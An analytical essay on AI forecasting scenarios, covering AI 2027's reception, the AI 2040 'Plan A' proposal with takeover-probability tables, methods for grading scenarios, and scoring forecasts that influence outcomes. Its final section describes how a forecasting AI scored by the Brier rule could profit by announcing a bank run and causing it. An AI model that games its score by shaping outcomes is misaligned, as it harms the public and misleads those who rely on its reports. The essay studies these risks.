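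**The story may make its future look inevitable.** The experiments on detail and belief suggest that a vivid story can make an outcome seem more likely, but they did not test whether readers thought it unavoidable. Huang mentioned one friend in AI safety who found the scenario depressing. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that some people had mistaken the team's best guess for a confident prediction, but that most had not. Neither had survey evidence.

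AI 2027 also has two endings, and changing two votes on a committee would switch between them, so it doesn't present the future as inevitable. Huang still found it bleak, because it leaves everyone's fate to a few people. She also objected to graphs that draw one line when the authors say their uncertainty is very wide, because the line anchors readers before they learn about the uncertainty.

**The story gives readers nothing to do.** This seems to be her strongest point. A 1965 experiment by Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones, *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, shows why it matters. They gave Yale students frightening or milder information about tetanus and urged them to get vaccinated. About 3% of those given only the information did so, compared with about 28% of those who also got a campus map marking the health centre and help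 planning when to go. More frightening information changed students' attitudes but did not noticeably increase vaccinations.

A tetanus jab is much easier to arrange than an international agreement on AI, so the experiment's numbers don't apply to AI scenarios. But the experiment suggests that AI 2027 could have worried many readers without leading them to do anything. Huang's interviewer proposed noting, at each turning point in the story, what a company or government could have done. That would have helped a congressional aide more than a member of the public, who can do little about OpenBrain's security or the committee's vote.

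The recommendations came fifteen months after the forecast. Releasing them together would have delayed the warning, which matters if AGI is only a few years away. But the team could have added a short list of actions in April 2025 without first writing a second scenario.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its recommendations on 9 July 2026 as another long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Thomas Larsen led the work, with Kokotajlo and four others. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". It describes what its authors think should happen and consider plausible enough to aim for.

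The story begins like AI 2027 but moves more slowly, and AI research is due to become fully automated in 2030. In 2029 the US president proposes an agreement to slow down, and China accepts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the agreement would work if neither country trusts the other, though Scott Alexander speaks there for himself and not for the project. The two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move them all to datacentres that both can inspect. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and large datacentres are hard to hide. Alexander reports an estimate that China could conceal about 1.5% of the chips, and that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

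If the US and China put inspectors in each other's datacentres, each government could see whether the other was holding back, which would ease the problem in the race game. *AI 2040* also includes a deterrent to cheating. According to *What Is AI 2040* (Hamamoto, 2026), an explainer from a Japanese consultancy, China builds its new datacentres in Canada and the US builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would risk losing its computing power to the other, and would have a reason to destroy its own datacentres first.

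Kokotajlo described four principles in an interview with the 80,000 Hours Podcast, published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026):

- **Buy time.** Governments slow AI research so that it makes steady progress without an intelligence explosion, the rapid improvement that could follow if AI automated its own research.
- **Make research transparent.** Companies publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations stay private.
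- **Spread AI widely.** Companies in many countries catch up, so that no small group controls the most powerful systems.
- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal fails, governments destroy the datacentres built under it, so that a renewed race doesn't start with far more computing power.

AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and the countries pause there while large numbers of these AIs help solve alignment. Around 2040 the countries begin handing authority to AIs they trust and move carefully towards superintelligence.

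In the story, as Hamamoto explains, the authors recommend carrying out Plan A and predict the effects that would follow. These predictions are conditional forecasts, so if the US never tries Plan A, that won't show they were wrong.

They also sketch several alternatives. The table gives the authors' figures as Hamamoto reported them in October 2026. The chances of avoiding a takeover are Lifland's medians, assuming the US attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column shows the range across five authors.

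| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a verified slowdown | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and uses its larger lead for safety work | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies through regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
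| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

There is also a Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier development, but the comparison has no takeover figure for it. In July, Rodriguez and Cox put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5% to 20%. The authors may have become less hopeful since then, or the earlier figure may cover more possibilities. Lawfare says Kokotajlo has changed his estimate, but its summary doesn't include the new one.

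The authors therefore expect the US to ignore their advice. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably won't listen. It might also be worth the effort. Lifland estimates the chance of an AI takeover at 72% under racing and 25% under Plan A, so if the scenario moved one percentage point of probability from racing to Plan A, the chance of a takeover would fall by 0.47 points. That would be a very large benefit from a piece of writing, but it depends on estimates that Lifland says he is not confident about.

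Plan A is not safe even by its authors' estimates. Lifland puts the chance of takeover under the plan at 28%, and Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that following it would carry roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thought every alternative was worse.

### Is the plan selectively optimistic?

A consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts of AI 2040 called the result an "optimistic forecast", somewhere between a prediction and a recommendation. He complained that readers can't tell which events the authors want, which they accept, and which they include because nothing better seemed realistic. The most important example is the handover to AIs in 2040. The authors may think that date is ideal, or they may think people could not maintain the agreement for longer.

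Astral Codex Ten gives the partial answer that, in the story, the US makes only good choices, while other countries behave believably and try to thwart the US when that suits them. The dates are also provisional. Alexander says the agreement can't safely last forever, because arms-control treaties tend to collapse and better technology would eventually let small groups build dangerous AI. But he would accept waiting until 2100 for superintelligence if trustworthy AIs advised it, and under Plan A the earlier pause can continue as long as alignment remains unsolved.

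These answers clarify what the authors mean, but someone who knows only the title will still think they recommend handing power to AIs in 2040. The consultant was probably right to suggest removing all the dates after the agreement, since the title of AI 2027 misled people about its authors' medians.

Assuming that America chooses well is fair up to a point, because advice has to describe what would happen if someone followed it. But Plan A needs America to keep choosing well from 2029 to 2040, through two more presidential elections. If the country had an 80% chance of keeping to the deal after each election, it would have a 64% chance of doing so after both, before considering China. Plan A does prepare for a breakdown, but a story in which the deal survives can make readers forget that risk.

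Their optimism also leaves out some political possibilities. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the US government never takes over the AI companies in the story, although a frightened public might well demand it. The consultant thought that domestic conflict over AI would make both governments cautious well before superintelligence. He also thought scenarios that treat a US–China race as the default could help cause one. Kokotajlo replied that he had some sympathy with the criticisms, but rejected a separate charge that the team had uncritically accepted a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

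Other critics think the plan isn't cautious enough, and some prefer Plan S. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, Kokotajlo agreed that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi lists the complaints that the scenario confuses realistic prediction with aspiration and that its events will never happen. He answers several such objections with "Not with that attitude" and tells the critics to find an alternative. That is a good reply to someone who rejects every ambitious plan, but it doesn't help a reader work out which parts of this one are realistic.

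AI 2040 puts the international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo, one of its authors, now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which rely heavily on American progress.

### Testing a policy by writing out how it unfolds

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains why the authors presented their advice as a story rather than an ordinary policy paper. To apply scenario scrutiny, someone who proposes a policy writes a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step she asks what happens next, and whether any company or government could do better for itself by acting differently. If she can't write the story without making somebody behave implausibly, the policy probably has a weakness.

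For example, a politician may say that America must beat China to AGI. If America does, and has a one-year lead, the politician still has to say whether America will sabotage China's projects, sell China access to AI, or let China catch up. Retraining programmes for workers who lose their jobs have a similar problem, because a general AI may soon be able to do the new jobs too.

The method also changed Plan A. Its writers wanted the US and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. So they added an urgent programme earlier in the story to develop it, and made that work a higher priority in the real world.

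AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. A blueprint doesn't prove that the builder deserves the contract, but a client would be unwise to hire a builder who can't produce one. Requiring a scenario is harsher on some policies than others. The group points out that making AI companies legally liable for harm would not settle what OpenBrain should do about Agent-4, but such a law may still reduce some smaller risk.

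One reader objected that governments often act against their own interests, and gave Donald Trump's tariffs as an example. Kokotajlo answered in the comments on AI Futures Project's post that a plan can rely on a leader behaving irrationally if its author gives a reason to expect it. Another reader thought that scenarios assume, without saying so, that somebody has the authority to order and enforce a pause. Checking for this assumption looks like a useful addition to the method, since Plan A depends on that authority.

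A more basic problem is that someone who writes a convincing story about her own policy succeeding may trust the policy too much. Tetlock's experts came to think futures more likely after working through detailed stories about them. AI Futures Project acknowledges this danger and recommends outside reviewers and several different scenarios. A tabletop exercise is probably a harder test than a story written alone, because the person playing China can look for ways to break the agreement that its author would not have thought of.

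### Choosing what to publish

A forecaster who expects readers to react to her forecast can publish the path she thinks most likely, several paths that depend on what people decide, or the path she recommends.

The path a forecaster thinks most likely is the easiest to check against events, and it shows people where she thinks they are heading. AI 2027 gained much of its audience this way. But a forecast of a single path is also the most likely to look wrong if people heed the warning and change course, and it can leave readers feeling that they have no choice.

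Branches show which decisions matter. If a government heeds the warning and slows down, events follow a different branch, and people can still judge what the forecaster said about that one. CFG did something similar, giving its scenarios several possible endings and identifying decisions for policymakers. But ten yes-or-no decisions produce 1,024 paths, so the forecaster must leave out nearly all of them. With enough branches, she can also claim that one was right whatever happens, unless she says beforehand how likely each one is. Good branches also take a lot of work. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that a contest for new scenarios drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

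A recommendation gives readers something to do and might help several governments settle on the same plan. It is also the hardest of these to test. If nobody follows it, we can't see whether it would have worked. If everyone follows it and nothing terrible happens, people will argue about whether it was necessary, as they did about the repairs made to computers before the year 2000. Readers also have more reason to suspect that a forecaster has adjusted her forecasts to support a policy once she is campaigning for it.

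AI 2040 combines all of these, with a recommended story, shorter sketches of the alternatives and odds for each. The odds do the most to separate advice from prediction, but they are in a supplement that many readers of the story won't open.

The best choice also depends on whether she is predicting what AI will be able to do or what people will decide. A single path with a range of dates is reasonable for how capable AI will be next year, because readers can hardly change that. For decisions that some of her readers may make, such as whether a government pauses AI development, she would do better to publish branches, say how likely she thinks each choice is, and label her own preference as advice.

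## Grading a scenario against events

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. They wanted to know which ones had come true and how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. If events follow a scenario but happen more slowly, forecasters can keep the predicted events and lengthen the timeline.

### How the authors measure the pace

They call their measure the pace of progress. A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are taking twice as long as in the story. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in early April 2025. In the story, AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June, but OpenAI got there in October. About two and a half months of the story took six months in reality, which is a pace of roughly 0.4. (Lifland later gave the team's own figure as 44%.)

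Lifland and Kokotajlo combined 15 numerical predictions into an overall estimate that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, events at the end of 2025 had reached about the point that the scenario reaches in late September 2025.

They use the same arithmetic to move the later dates. They count 1.75 years from publication to when the scenario's AI takes over coding, around the start of 2027, and another year to superintelligence. Dividing both intervals by 0.65 gives 2.7 years and 1.5 years, so AI would take over coding in late 2027 and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. They also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and allowing for that moves the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

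The headline figure depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gives 58% to 66%. Weighting all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

As a made-up example, suppose the seven predictions about computing power had an average pace of 95% and the other eight averaged 57.5%. The mean of all 15 is then 75%. But if computing power is one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four also average 57.5%, the mean is 65%.

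The table applies the authors' simple arithmetic, without their allowance for slower growth, to each way of averaging.

| Way of averaging | Pace | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| Headline | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of all 15 | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of all 15 | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

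The choice of average therefore moves the first date by eleven months. Lifland and Kokotajlo had a sensible reason for using categories. They are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. They also published the other averages and chose a headline figure that is less flattering to their scenario. But AI 2027 didn't include weights, so they had to choose them when they already knew the results.

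### The main predictions

Annualised revenue in the table means a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| AI company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 real programming problems. Lifland and Kokotajlo took the best score at publication to be 72%, so AI 2027 predicted a gain of 13 points, to 85%, in a few months. The actual gain was 2.5 points. The size of the miss depends on which scores count. Aaron Staley, commenting on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, wrote that AI 2027 should have defined the starting score. When it was published, the top score on the public leaderboard was 65% or less, but one model had reached about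 70% by making many attempts at each problem and picking the best. By that summer, another model had scored 80.2% in the same way. If such scores count, AI 2027 missed by about 5 points instead of 10.

The worst grade was for how much AI speeds up AI research. When a blogger pointed out that the pace for this item was only 17%, Kokotajlo replied that the team was being harsh on itself. AI 2027 had assumed too high a speed-up at the start. By the end of 2025, the authors' estimate had risen to about where they had originally thought it stood in early 2025. The speed-up had grown at about the expected rate, but because it started from a lower level, it registered as almost no progress on the pace measure.

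Kokotajlo is right that 17% exaggerates the problem. The lower speed-up still matters, because research in the story takes off only once the speed-up is large, and a lower start means a longer wait. The speed-up matters more to AI 2027's plot than any other number, but nobody can measure it well. In METR's randomised trial, programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, while Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI doubled their coding speed.

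The grade for the length of coding tasks depends on which version of the forecast a grader uses. Lifland and Kokotajlo looked at the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical path from their April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had shared at the time, which contained an error.

The figure of 0.66 seems right for judging what the public was told, because people saw the graph. The figure of 1.04 is more useful for deciding what to expect next, but it depends on choosing one of the model's many possible paths, in this case a central one among those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. The forecast for the end of 2026 is even less definite. A path at AI 2027's speed reaches tasks that take about three working weeks in the old model and about a year in the newer one, so one forecast could look like a success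 and the other like a bad miss.

Computing power was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The authors' best guess was that no company had trained a model with much more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Companies rarely publish such figures, so the authors graded this prediction against their own estimate.

### The August 2026 grades

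Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead graded the scenario again in August 2026, which seems to be their latest grading. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the type of average. They used 75% to calculate dates, and at that pace AI would take over coding in mid-2027.

The rise from 65% to 75% does not by itself show that AI sped up, because the list of predictions changed. The later grading omitted the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, which was far off, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025, which had mostly done well. It also left out the Chinese company's computing power for lack of data and graded the research speed-up from public and internal models separately. Some of these changes raise the result and others lower it. Measuring how much AI had sped up would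 have required grading the same list twice.

Their largest error was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier. They may well be right about the survey, but forecasters look for faults in a measure mainly when it contradicts their forecast, so replacing measures afterwards would make the grades too generous.

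The authors thought the story's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. They considered the mid-2026 section, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects, more of a miss, because they would probably have heard about such a merger.

They also judged it "basically right" that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones. On their blog, they cite an analysis that puts the gap at about 7 months. The copy of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors forum posts, gives about 4 months and reaches the same verdict, adding that the index behind the figure arguably understates the gap. Both figures may be close enough to six months, but nobody had said beforehand how large an error would still count as right.

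### Grades for the story itself

In February Lifland and Kokotajlo also reviewed the text for 2025 and concluded that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace. AI 2027 correctly predicted that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants and that few people would use them. OpenAI released such an agent in July 2025, with an animation of it booking a trip, but it attracted few users. AI 2027 also correctly predicted that coding agents would do much better. By September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year.

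Other predictions were easy. A long passage describes how companies pretrain and post-train their models. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that this was already true when they published. The passage makes the story more realistic, but it shouldn't earn any credit as a forecast.

Several predictions were vague. AI 2027 said that companies would "frequently" update their models with new training. A reader commenting on the grades that AI Futures Project published took this to mean daily or weekly updates and gave the prediction a B or B minus. Kokotajlo replied that constant learning doesn't begin until 2027 in the scenario. "Frequently" is vague enough that both readings are reasonable.

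The authors judged the prediction about biological weapons to be on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved their models to higher risk levels. Another reader objected that the companies had done so partly as a precaution. The "on track" rating was too generous, because Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards. The studies behind the companies' decisions also mostly tested whether AI helps beginners, not whether it helps experts get past the hardest steps.

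In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead at no more than two months, but did not name the leader. A reader doubted that any company was ahead overall, since different companies were better at different things. This error matters more than its place in the list suggests, because the committee in the story can either protect OpenBrain's lead or give it up.

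The same reader noticed that the grades left out an apparent miss. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for months, but in reality the public seemed to get new coding models about a month after the companies did. One of the authors agreed and wrote, "I just forgot to mention this in the post, my bad." The omission was probably an honest mistake, but authors grading their own work are more likely to forget a miss than a hit.

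Another commenter asked how the predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct if the team's own graph showed that no real model could yet complete tasks as long as those Agent-1 can complete. The numerical and written grades can disagree like this because a grader can match a description such as "great at helping with AI research" to a much weaker model.

### Outside assessments

People outside the team have mostly judged the scenario favorably. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly everything due in August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and described reality as "roughly one month behind". That is closer to the 65% figure than it looks, because a one-month delay so early in the story implies a slower pace. If the first five months of the story took six, events moved at about 83% of the predicted pace. At that pace the delay would keep growing, and the start of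 2027 in the story would arrive more than four months late.

An independent tracker followed 53 of the scenario's predictions. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, which the tracker's creator posted in April 2026, reports that 51% of them were confirmed, ahead or on track.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
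| Not yet testable | 9 |

None of these labels means "wrong". A prediction can be labelled late or emerging for years without counting as a failure, so the table can't show how often the scenario predicted the wrong direction.

The tracker's creator considers the 51% broadly in line with the authors' 65%, but the two numbers measure different things. If everything in a scenario happened in order at 65% of the predicted speed, none of its predictions would come true on time.

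The tracker found that most capabilities were behind AI 2027's schedule but some dangers were ahead of it, so a single pace cannot describe how events compare with the scenario. For example, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in software. AI 2027 expected comparable hacking ability from Agent-2 about a year later, in early 2027.

The tracker's creator has no connection with the AI Futures Project but checks the tracker against the project's own grades where possible, so it is not fully independent of them. One reader of the February grades posted an estimate from ChatGPT, which started from the authors' 65% and adjusted it to 70%.

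FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting group, is a more credible critic. Its forecasters studied the team's timelines model before publication and made their own versions. They predicted that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive because of research bottlenecks, companies' commercial interests and government intervention, and they found the scenario far-fetched. A year later they wrote that many of its specific predictions were "scarily close" to reality. Their praise is stronger evidence than praise from admirers because they had expected to disagree, though they were not complete outsiders, having helped with the forecast.

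### What 2026 Looks Like

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander introduced AI 2027 as the promised sequel to *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 post.

The post did well on technology. Kokotajlo foresaw reasoning in written steps, chip export controls and roughly how large training runs would become. He guessed that the largest run through 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 calculations, which is close to outside estimates for the largest models of that time. He predicted some advances later than they happened. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was beating most human players online in 2022.

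His predictions about society were less accurate. He expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into political territories, and has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. AI 2027 has a similar weakness, since two of its clearest misses so far concern public opinion and the Chinese government.

This is an impressive record for a post written more than a year before ChatGPT, but people noticed it and asked for a sequel because it had turned out well. Many others were making predictions about AI. *2025 in AI predictions* grades a collection of them, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which it marks mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are among the most famous open problems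 in mathematics, and none of the models solved one that year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of people who publish AI scenarios are skilled forecasters, that a skilled forecaster has a 30% chance of producing a record as good as Kokotajlo's, and that anyone else has a 2% chance. Out of 1,000 forecasters, 15 skilled ones and 19 lucky ones would have such a record. The probability that a forecaster is skilled therefore rises from 5% to about 44% once we know he has such a record. That is a large increase, but luck is still slightly more likely than skill.

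Alexander's post has a smaller example of the same problem. It cites Macroscopic Ventures' early investment in Anthropic as a practical form of successful AI forecasting. Macroscopic is the firm of another team member, Jonas Vollmer, and Anthropic was worth $60 billion by the time of the post. To judge the firm's foresight, a reader would also need to know about its failed investments.

AI 2027 is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's forecasting than the post that made his name. People already regarded him as a good forecaster when he published AI 2027, so they can't have picked him out because of how its predictions turned out.

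### The AI 2025 survey

AI 2027's grades are more informative when compared with those of other forecasters who made predictions for the same year. The newsletter AI Digest asked people to predict what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, and 421 answered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
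|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
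| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Some of the starting values went out of date while the survey was still open, when OpenAI announced a model that scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. The forecasts for those two benchmarks were therefore easier than they look.

The respondents were closest on two of the tests. Like AI 2027, they overestimated progress on SWE-bench and public concern. They did much worse on revenue. AI 2027's forecast for OpenAI was only 10% too low, but it was published in April 2025, when newer figures were available than the survey's, which dated partly from August 2024.

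Respondents to the survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. A standard way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. These three forecasts average about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to rank forecasters.

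Epoch AI also found that people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did only slightly worse than people who expected it later, and the difference could easily be chance. Someone can be right about next year's test scores and wrong about what will follow from them. A good record for 2025 is therefore weak evidence about an intelligence explosion in 2027.

### Comparing the scenario with a plain trend

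A forecaster deserves credit for a detailed story only if the story predicts better than a much simpler method, such as extending recent trends. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for all 15 of AI 2027's graded predictions, but it is possible for two of them.

Staley extended the trend in SWE-bench scores for one family of Anthropic's models and got about 84% for August 2025. AI 2027 predicted 85%. The best score was 74.5%, so both figures were about 10 percentage points too high.

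The scenario did better on revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents to the AI 2025 survey expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would put OpenAI's between $11 billion and $16.5 billion. AI 2027 predicted $18 billion, and the result was about $20 billion. AI 2027 was probably closer in part because it was written with three more months of news.

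Extending a trend can also predict results better than intuition. Epoch AI thinks respondents' forecasts for Cybench were too low partly because they thought of it as a hard test and did not extend its existing trend.

AI 2027 and a simple trend gave nearly the same coding task lengths for 2025. The table starts from the scenario's 30-minute tasks in April 2025 and compares a steady doubling every four months with the scenario's doublings, which speed up over time.

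| Date | Steady doubling | AI 2027's accelerating doubling |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 2.4 hours | 2.9 hours |
| End of 2026 | 19 hours | About 375 hours |

These measurements are too rough to distinguish 2.4 hours from 2.9. A year later the gap is about twentyfold, but by then the tasks are so long that it is difficult to test AI on them. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. The predictions that set AI 2027 apart from an ordinary optimistic forecast are mostly about events forecast for dates after they graded it.

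### Rules for a fair grade

A forecaster should publish a list of claims along with the story, and say how much each claim will count and how closely events must match it. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, nearly does this. Each of its predictions names an event or threshold and a deadline about a year away, and its authors never edit the wording afterwards. They still grade themselves, and they warn readers to be suspicious of partial successes. For 2025 they recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Their success rate is 20% if partial hits count as failures and 70% if they count as successes, so a forecaster should also decide beforehand how to count partial hits.

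A grader can also say in advance what would change her mind. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for Aschenbrenner's essay, and marks some claims as wrong and others as still open. It does not count his forecast of AI revenue as a success, despite favourable headlines, because revenue was well behind the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched. The scorecard also points out that concrete claims get the most scrutiny. This can be unfair to forecasters who give numbers, since vaguer rivals have fewer visible errors.

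Grades should cover what the forecaster left out, because a scenario could get every prediction right and still miss the most important events of the period. To check for omissions, someone who hasn't just reread the scenario could list the 20 biggest developments in AI during that time, then count how many the scenario included. The list would probably include the American decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell better chips to China. AI 2027 has nothing like it, and in its story China falls behind partly because it can't get enough chips.

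Graders should have no stake in the result. Two graders, preferably one who expects AI to advance quickly and one who doesn't, could grade the same list of predictions separately and publish both sets of marks. Where they disagree, the prediction was probably too vague. Each mark should also appear beside the prediction of a simple trend based only on data from before the scenario was published.

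Finally, graders should not count linked predictions as separate evidence. A surge of investment in AI would raise spending on chips, the number of datacentres, and company valuations together. A forecaster would get all three right or all three wrong depending on whether they foresaw the surge. If every pair of n results has a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unconnected, 1 if they always move together), their average is about as informative as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) unconnected results.

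With a correlation of 0.8, the seven predictions about computing power provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. If the correlation among all of AI 2027's predictions were 0.3, which is only a guess, the authors' 15 would be equivalent to about 2.9 independent predictions and the tracker's 53 to about 3.2. A grader would therefore learn almost nothing new from adding 38 more predictions from the same story. She would learn more from a few that could fail for different reasons, such as predictions about test scores, public opinion and what China's government does.

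## Scoring a forecast that moves its outcome

The grading methods described so far, like the standard rules for scoring probability forecasts, assume that the forecaster can't affect the outcome. If she can, the standard rules may give her a better score for publishing a probability she knows is wrong.

### Why honesty pays when a forecast has no effect

The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who says 20% gets a penalty of 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't.

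Suppose she believes the chance is 20% and her forecast can't affect it. If she publishes p, her expected loss is 0.2(1 − p)² + 0.8p², which equals (p − 0.2)² + 0.16. The first term is a penalty for inaccuracy, and it is zero only if she publishes 0.2. The second term, 0.2 × 0.8, reflects how unpredictable the event is, and nothing she publishes will change it. Her expected loss is therefore 0.16 if she honestly publishes 0.2, compared with 0.20 if she publishes 0 and 0.25 if she publishes 0.5.

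A scoring rule is proper if an honest report always gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the grader used the absolute gap between forecast and outcome instead of squaring it, a forecaster who believed the chance was 0.2 and published p would have an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.6p, so she would do best by publishing 0. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, is strictly proper like the Brier score but penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

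### Why honesty can stop paying when it has one

Now suppose people react gradually to her forecast, so that the real chance is r(p) = 0.10 + 0.5p, as in an earlier example. The only correct forecast is 0.20. Her expected loss is (p − r(p))² + r(p)(1 − r(p)), and her forecast now affects both terms. The sum simplifies to 0.10 + 0.3p.

| Published chance | Real chance | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from unpredictability | Total |
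|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.1275 | 0.13 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

She scores best by reporting 0%, even though the event then has a 10% chance of happening. The false report adds a small penalty for inaccuracy, but it also makes the event less likely and therefore easier to predict. Making the event less likely may be welcome if it is a disaster, but her score would be the same if it were a cure for a disease.

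The problem remains even if she tells the truth. Suppose there are two fixed points, 0.1 and 0.95, so either forecast would be correct if she published it. Her expected loss is 0.09 at the first and 0.0475 at the second, so she can roughly halve it by publishing the second. In the earlier datacentre example, the fixed points were 0.1 and 0.7, with losses of 0.09 and 0.21, so the lower one scored better. The Brier score favours whichever fixed point is closer to 0 or 1, regardless of which is better for people.

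The bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues shows both problems. The newspaper AI's forecast has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the Brier score treats 0.1 and 0.9 as equally good, with an expected loss of 0.09 each. But the AI can get a lower loss than either by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the real chance of a run to about 95% and lowers the expected loss to about 0.05. Training the AI on this score could therefore teach it to start bank runs.

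### How general the problem is

A different scoring rule would not solve this. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a model in which the chance of an event moves part of the way towards the forecast. The response function in the table is the case where the chance starts at 0.2 and moves halfway. In this model, no strictly proper scoring rule makes the honest report the best one unless the chance starts at exactly 0, 0.5 or 1.

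In Chan's model, the client can also audit the forecaster and fine her, with an expected fine that grows with the gap between her report and the true chance. Fines make her more honest, but never completely honest. In the example above, if the expected fine is 1.5 times the squared gap, her best report rises from 0 to 0.10. If it is 15 times the squared gap, her best report is 0.19. A small enough lie always benefits her, because as the lie shrinks, the expected fine shrinks much faster than the benefit from lying.

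Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed fee instead of scoring the forecast, and relying on the fines alone. This is difficult, as Chan acknowledges, because the auditor needs some idea of the true chance. An auditor of AI 2027 could check the reasoning, as the physicist who criticised its timelines model did, but could not check the true chance of a superhuman coder in 2027.

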